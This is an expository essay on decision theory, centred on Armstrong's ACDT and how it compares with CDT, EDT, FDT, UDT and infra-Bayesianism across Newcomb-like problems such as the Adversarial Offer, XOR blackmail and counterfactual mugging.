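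Some causal theorists have the agent deliberate until her beliefs stop changing. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) describes the procedure. The agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident that she will choose it, revises her beliefs about the prediction to match, and then repeats these steps. In a single round of Armstrong's game, this leads her to p = 1/2. Both numbers then look worth +1 and leaving is worth 0, so she is certain to play. If Omega can foresee how she will break the tie, deliberating leaves her no better off.

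Solomon reaches the same conclusion about the Frustrater, a problem devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If the predictor expected her to take a box, it left that box empty and put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Under CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so the agent rejects the envelope, and deliberating for longer doesn't help.

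Solomon suggests that a causal agent could take the envelope because she dislikes risk. She would give less weight to the chance of a better outcome, for example by squaring its probability. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, she values either box at $31.25 and prefers the $40. He doesn't claim that she always will, since she prefers a box again if she is sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope.

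The same rule can keep a buyer out of the Adversarial Offer. If he thinks each box is equally likely to be full or empty, he values a purchase at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25. But a seller who is 90% accurate can afford to raise the prize to $5. The buyer then values a box at −$1 + 0.25 × $5 = +$0.25 and buys it, though he loses $0.50 on average. Caution makes him harder to exploit, but he still ignores the evidence his own choice provides about the box.

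Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more promising change, in which the buyer could keep several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, neither box looks worth buying. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The commenter's undecided agent would also have a reason to walk away, but only if we drop the usual assumption that she should act on a single set of probabilities.

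### Paying not to be asked

The causal agent may also pay to avoid the offer. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday and therefore buy a box. On Monday that purchase is still in the future, so he estimates its value as an outside observer would and gets −$0.25, which makes paying $0.20 look better. The seller has a Dutch book against him, a series of deals that guarantees he loses money.

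Causal decision theorists already accept that their advice can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, they would commit to one-boxing only while they could still influence the prediction. That explanation doesn't work here, because the seller made her prediction before the buyer made either decision. The only relevant change between Monday and Tuesday is that on Tuesday the buyer is choosing whether to buy a box.

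He could avoid the certain loss by following the plan he would have committed to on Monday, to refuse both offers. This approach makes no difference to the original Adversarial Offer, which has only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that it can give odd results. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have chosen before her first decision, she one-boxes, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the prediction. If she had no peppermint decision to make, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would two-box.

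In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the beliefs he held before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a form of CDT in which an option must look best at the moment of choice. No option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. He even does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

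Schwarz says that if the seller can foresee how it will end, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could also understand someone who said rationality gives no answer. Paying the $0.20 would then make sense for a buyer who expected to do something stupid on Tuesday.

Schwarz's version of CDT never recommends buying a box, so it avoids the charge that CDT tells people to waste money. But his case where buying is profitable assumes an unpredictable buyer, while Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that theirs is predictable. Schwarz relies on intuition to conclude that a predictable buyer should keep his dollar, an answer EDT reaches by calculation.

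Abram Demski used Death in Damascus to find another way to take money from a causal agent. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post he later replaced with a revised argument, the agent chooses a city and can buy a side bet at the same time. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Under CDT, she assigns a 50% chance to surviving, so she values the bet at +0.5 and buys it. Once she has chosen her city, she expects to die there and sells the bet back for 0.5, which leaves her with a loss of 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

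In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a case in which an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) turns down free money. A very reliable brain scan has predicted which of two boxes she will not end up taking, and that box contains $1,000,000. She can pick a box now, or take $1,000 and pick a box in five minutes. Taking the $1,000 has no effect on which box she picks or where the million is. Under CDT, at least one of the boxes has at least an even chance of containing the million if she takes it now. If she waits, her choice counts as a future event, and she should expect to pick the empty box. CDT therefore recommends choosing immediately and forgoing the $1,000. Ahmed shows that deliberating until her beliefs settle doesn't change this. Causal theorists often accuse one-boxers of giving up a free $1,000, but CDT recommends doing so in this case.

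## ACDT: a causal theory that learns extra links

After fifty straight losses, a causal agent can be nearly certain that Omega will match her next number, but she still compares her options as if the prediction had nothing to do with her choice. Armstrong's ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", changes her graph so that she can use what she has learned. It has four steps:

1. Cut every arrow into the decision, as CDT does.
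2. Add possible arrows from the decision to any other fact in the graph, including facts already in the past.
3. Work out from experience which of the resulting graphs predicts best.
4. Choose the act with the best expected effects on that graph, as CDT would.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers two main graphs. In the first, CDT's, nothing connects her decision to Omega's prediction. The second adds an arrow from the decision to the prediction. If she has already tried both options a few times, she has usually found the opaque box full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing. Only the second graph accounts for this, so she adopts it and takes one box.

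Taken literally, the new arrow means that her choice changes the past. Armstrong takes no position on what the arrow stands for. He admits that adding arrows may seem gratuitous, but says that cutting them was gratuitous too. He says the added arrows undo some of the damage in a form a causal agent can understand, since she ignores the causes of her actions but considers their consequences. He also argues that we learned about causality from experience, and would think of it differently if we met predictors every day.

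A causal theorist would defend cutting because it gives the right answer in the smoking lesion problem. Armstrong doesn't discuss that case in *ACDT*, but his agent can get it right if she learns from her own trials. Whether or not she has the lesion, a scan would show the same result on days when she smokes and days when she abstains, whereas Omega's prediction changes with her choice. But if she relied on statistics about other people, she would see far more cancer among smokers and might add an arrow that makes her give up smoking for no benefit.

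One commenter found it easier to believe in an acausal decision theory than in a different causal structure, and suggested an agent that is uncertain about decision theories and tries several until one works. A reply described a "teleological world", like films in which every minor skill the hero learns turns out to be vital later. People there would have a different idea of causality. This supports Armstrong's claim that experience could change our view of causality, but an agent who knows how Omega works has no need to change hers, because she can explain the match between her choice and Omega's prediction without any influence on the past.

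The same commenter worried about rewards for false beliefs. If Omega paid only people who believed that 19 + 2 = 20, an agent who tried out different answers might settle on 20. ACDT has some protection against this because it selects graphs by how well they predict, not by how much the agent earns by using them.

### Which arrow it learns

In the "predictors exist" game, the useful arrow runs from the agent's number to Omega's. Suppose she is 1% confident in a graph with this arrow, where Omega always matches her number, and 99% confident in one where Omega's number is a coin toss. A loss is twice as likely on the first graph, so each loss doubles the odds in favour of that graph. After seven losses the odds are 128 to 99, and she leaves because she expects another round to be worse.

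Rohin Shah discussed both posts in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In his draft summary, he described the causal agent as trying to randomise. Armstrong pointed out that the agent would see no need to, and Shah corrected it. In the revised summary, Shah attributes ACDT's success to its ability to learn that the predictor is accurate, but a causal agent can also learn this and still fail to use it.

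Armstrong next has the agent play a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An ACDT agent cannot state that the two players are identical, but it can notice that they always make the same choice, draw an arrow from its decision to the copy's, and cooperate.

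In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent is dying of thirst in the desert when a selfish driver stops. He will take her to town if she will pay him $100 there, and he is very good at reading faces. A causal agent knows she will have no reason to pay once she is safe. The driver sees this and leaves her to die. An ACDT agent learns a causal link from her decision in town to the driver's earlier judgement, so she pays.

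This last answer depends on a step Armstrong doesn't spell out. When she decides, she can already see that she is in town, and if she treats that as fixed, refusing saves her $100. To pay, she has to recalculate everything that her new arrow leads to, including whether she reached town, and hold fixed only the observed facts that her decision doesn't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares count the hitchhiker as a case where FDT does better than both CDT and EDT, because once she has arrived, paying neither causes a better outcome nor is evidence of one.

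### XOR blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never makes a mistake. The table compares 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse.

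| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters received | 990 | 10 |
| Letter recipients with termites | 0 | 10 |
| Average loss per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Paying costs $990 more on average and doesn't prevent any termites. A CDT agent therefore refuses, which Armstrong calls the simple and correct answer. An EDT agent pays, because someone who has received the letter and pays is certain to have no termites.

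ACDT has to consider an arrow from the decision to the letter, which reflects the predictor's method, and one from the decision to the termites, which reflects EDT's mistake. Armstrong expects it to learn, after enough similar cases, that the termite arrow does not improve accuracy.

Whether it does depends on what the agent records. She decides only when a letter arrives. If she records only those occasions, she finds termites every time she refused and none when she paid, as the termite arrow predicts. To see the mistake, she needs the first row of the table, where the termite rate is the same for both kinds of owner. That means she also has to count the times when no letter came, and record her policy (what she would have done if one had come) as well as her acts.

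Even with the right arrow, her choice depends on the order in which she reasons. After getting the letter, she could suppose that she pays and then ask what the letter implies. It would imply a sound house, so she would pay. To refuse, she has to first decide how likely termites are given the letter, then hold that probability fixed while she compares paying with refusing. The same procedure makes her pay the driver. It gives all of Armstrong's answers so far, so the definition of ACDT has to include it.

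Armstrong mentions a safer version that adds arrows only to facts that had arrows leading into the decision. An agent using it would consider an arrow to the letter but never one to the termites, so it would never pay. He rejected this version because one of those facts, the agent's decision algorithm, is a logical object that may not exist in the physical world. He wanted ACDT agents to be able to consider more kinds of model.

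Demski would object to the refusal. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he says he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose expectations about what would happen if she acted differ from her expectations given that she acts. He concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals. An owner who gives herself some chance of paying the letter has this mismatch. If she is certain she will refuse, her expectations given that she pays are undefined, so the two can't be compared. Demski also admits that EDT agents do "silly things" in the Troll Bridge problem, and paying the letter seems silly too, given the extra $990.

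### Counterfactual mugging

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An ACDT agent refuses, because she never makes a decision that she could link causally to the prize. She decides only if the coin lands tails, and Omega awards the prize only if it lands heads.

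The agent might learn to pay if she met the problem often and noticed that people who pay on tails receive money on heads. Armstrong thought this was too much of a hack "even for a hack-y method like this". He preferred to let her draw arrows from her policy or her code, which is the same on heads and tails. An arrow can then run from the policy to Omega's prediction on heads.

His earlier work suggests that this isn't enough. In *Naive TDT, Bayes nets, and counterfactual mugging* (2012), he examined why a simple version of TDT might fail the same problem, with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize. He reduced the graph to the coin and the agent's decision algorithm, which together determine the money. Before the toss, setting the algorithm to "give $1,000 on tails" is worth $499,500. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, the same setting on the same graph loses her $1,000.

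The algorithm in that graph already acts as a policy, and the agent still refuses to pay. To make ACDT pay in a single mugging, Armstrong would also have to make it ignore how the coin landed, which is what makes UDT updateless. In a long series of muggings, a policy node would be enough, because a policy of paying earns an average of $4,950 a round from then on.

Armstrong concluded in 2012 that the problem lay in updating on information. He also noticed that simple TDT might pay if Omega made its prediction by simulating the agent. Being told "tails" would then not prove that the coin had landed tails, since she might be the simulation. (He had first described TDT as cutting the algorithm off from the history of the universe. A commenter explained that TDT cuts nothing and instead takes the program's starting state as known, and he corrected the post.)

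### What the other theories assume

TDT and UDT assume that equivalent algorithms in equivalent situations produce equivalent results. An agent who accepts this can one-box the first time she meets Omega. An ACDT agent doesn't start with this assumption, so if she has only watched Omega play against other people, she must first learn that what happens to agents like her is evidence about her own causal graph.

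*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. It includes a test that measures how similar two models are by how often they choose the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Random answers would agree about 34.1% of the time, so an ACDT agent would need to see more agreement than that before treating another model's experience as relevant to her own.

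ACDT avoids one of FDT's difficulties, because an ACDT agent never has to imagine a mathematical function returning a different answer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why FDT needs such impossible suppositions. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. His proposal resembles ACDT with a policy in place of the decision, and like ACDT it leaves open how she should work out what else would then be true.

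Armstrong suggests that an ACDT agent could learn faster with better priors, meaning her beliefs before she has any experience. We could ask what evidence would convince us that an accurate predictor existed, and have the agent favour the matching graph when she sees that evidence. Giving her facts about algorithms and their similarities would bring her even closer to UDT. He concludes that ACDT with "the correct priors" is close to various acausal theories. This is true, but the priors would have to contain most of what those theories leave unexplained, such as when two algorithms count as similar.

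Priors matter most when the agent meets a problem only once. An agent who simulates Newcomb's problem instead of playing it, as one commenter assumed a clever agent would, can learn only what her existing model implies. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the extra arrow belongs in the graph and $1,000 less if it doesn't. An agent who weighs the two graphs by their probabilities will one-box if she is just over 0.1% confident in the arrow. If she uses only the likelier graph, as a literal reading of Armstrong's procedure suggests, she needs to be more than 50% confident.

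### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, two agents reach a deal although neither can affect the other, because each can predict what the other will do. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) calls a deal "fully" acausal if the agents will never interact, such as a deal between you and a copy of you in another universe. A deal with a copy in the next room is different, because you will interact after you have both chosen.

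An ACDT agent can learn from the copy in the next room because it eventually finds out what the copy did. With a copy in another universe, a graph with an arrow between the two decisions and a graph without one predict the same observations, so nothing the agent ever sees of the trade itself can favour either graph. Armstrong compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which you never see the money, which may go to a charity that may not exist, and never find out whether Omega exists.

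He thinks an ACDT agent could reach such trades only gradually. She would have to get used to predictors, then learn to trust hypothetical arguments enough to apply them where she can never check the result. Whether she did would depend on how she generalises. He grants that some people may see her reluctance as an advantage.

### Trying the other option

An agent who always takes both boxes will always find the opaque one empty. A graph with an arrow from her decision to the prediction explains this, but so does a graph on which Omega never fills the box. To find out which is right, she has to try one-boxing, which would lose her $1,000 according to her original graph. Over a long series of games this is a cheap experiment, but Armstrong's four steps don't include it.

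Sometimes the agent can't run the experiment. *Stuck Exploration*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, describes a repeated version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which staying in the desert carries a large penalty instead of killing her. Suppose she decides to test what happens if she doesn't pay the next time she is in town. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves her in the desert, so she can't complete the test as long as she keeps to her plan. She learns nothing from this if she records only what she does in town, but if she also records her plans, every day in the desert is evidence that planning not to pay leads to the penalty.

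Randomising creates a different difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn the average reward for each act and increasingly choose whichever act looks best. In its version of Newcomb's problem, Omega knows the agent's probability of one-boxing but can't predict individual choices. The reward for one-boxing is 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing adds 5 in either case.

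If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 10p + 5
- Her policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

Her policy does best when p is 1, which earns her 10 a round. But at any given p, two-boxing appears to be worth 5 more, so she moves towards it and ends up with 5 a round. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which here means always two-boxing. In some other problems she never settles on a policy.

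This is a serious problem for ACDT, because at a fixed p her individual choices give her no information about whether the box is full. The extra arrow doesn't improve accuracy, so she has no reason to draw it. She could discover the connection by trying different values of p and recording the results of each, but that again means attaching the arrow to her policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that assign values directly to policies learn to choose the best one.

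The difficulty disappears if Omega predicts each act with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way Omega doesn't foresee. An ordinary learner then discovers that one-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act almost randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probability of each act.

### Kosoy's alternative

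Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented that ACDT was essentially her own earlier proposal. Philosophers usually give the agent a model of the world, while Kosoy's agents learn one. Her example was AIXI, an idealised learning agent, which would learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem because its model would predict that one-boxing makes the money appear. Armstrong agreed that the proposals were similar. He thought the main difference was that her agent learns the whole model, while his starts with a causal graph and learns only the acausal additions.

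He worried that an agent that already believed in ordinary causality might waste a lot of time searching for a physical link between its choice and the box. Kosoy answered that an agent could reasonably be surprised by Omega and suspect a trick for a while. She added that the laws of physics already predict everything an agent does, so someone who understands them shouldn't find Omega so strange.

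Kosoy had since developed her idea into "quasi-Bayesianism", whose agent does pay in counterfactual mugging. The agent imagines an opponent called Murphy, who guesses in advance whether it will pay. It receives an enormous reward if it ever proves a guess wrong, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose the prize is 1 and the payment is 0.1. If the agent pays, the worst case is that Murphy guesses correctly, which gives the agent 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 a round. If it refuses, a correct guess leaves it with 0, so it pays.

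A commenter objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens when Omega is wrong, and that the outcome isn't an enormous reward. Kosoy replied that the agent's beliefs about this don't matter if it learns the behavior that earns the most. This reply works for repeated problems, where we can judge the agent by its winnings, but it does less to explain why paying is rational in a single case.

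She later called the theory infra-Bayesianism. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she said it was meant to deal with worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent and gave it a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy for those prizes.

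That experiment doesn't test what Armstrong wanted to know, because the program starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues state that the program has nothing to learn in this problem. Their agent does learn in another experiment, where one of two options may carry a small risk of disaster, but that experiment has no predictor. Armstrong had invited readers to train a neural network to follow ACDT on his examples, and nobody appears to have published such a network.
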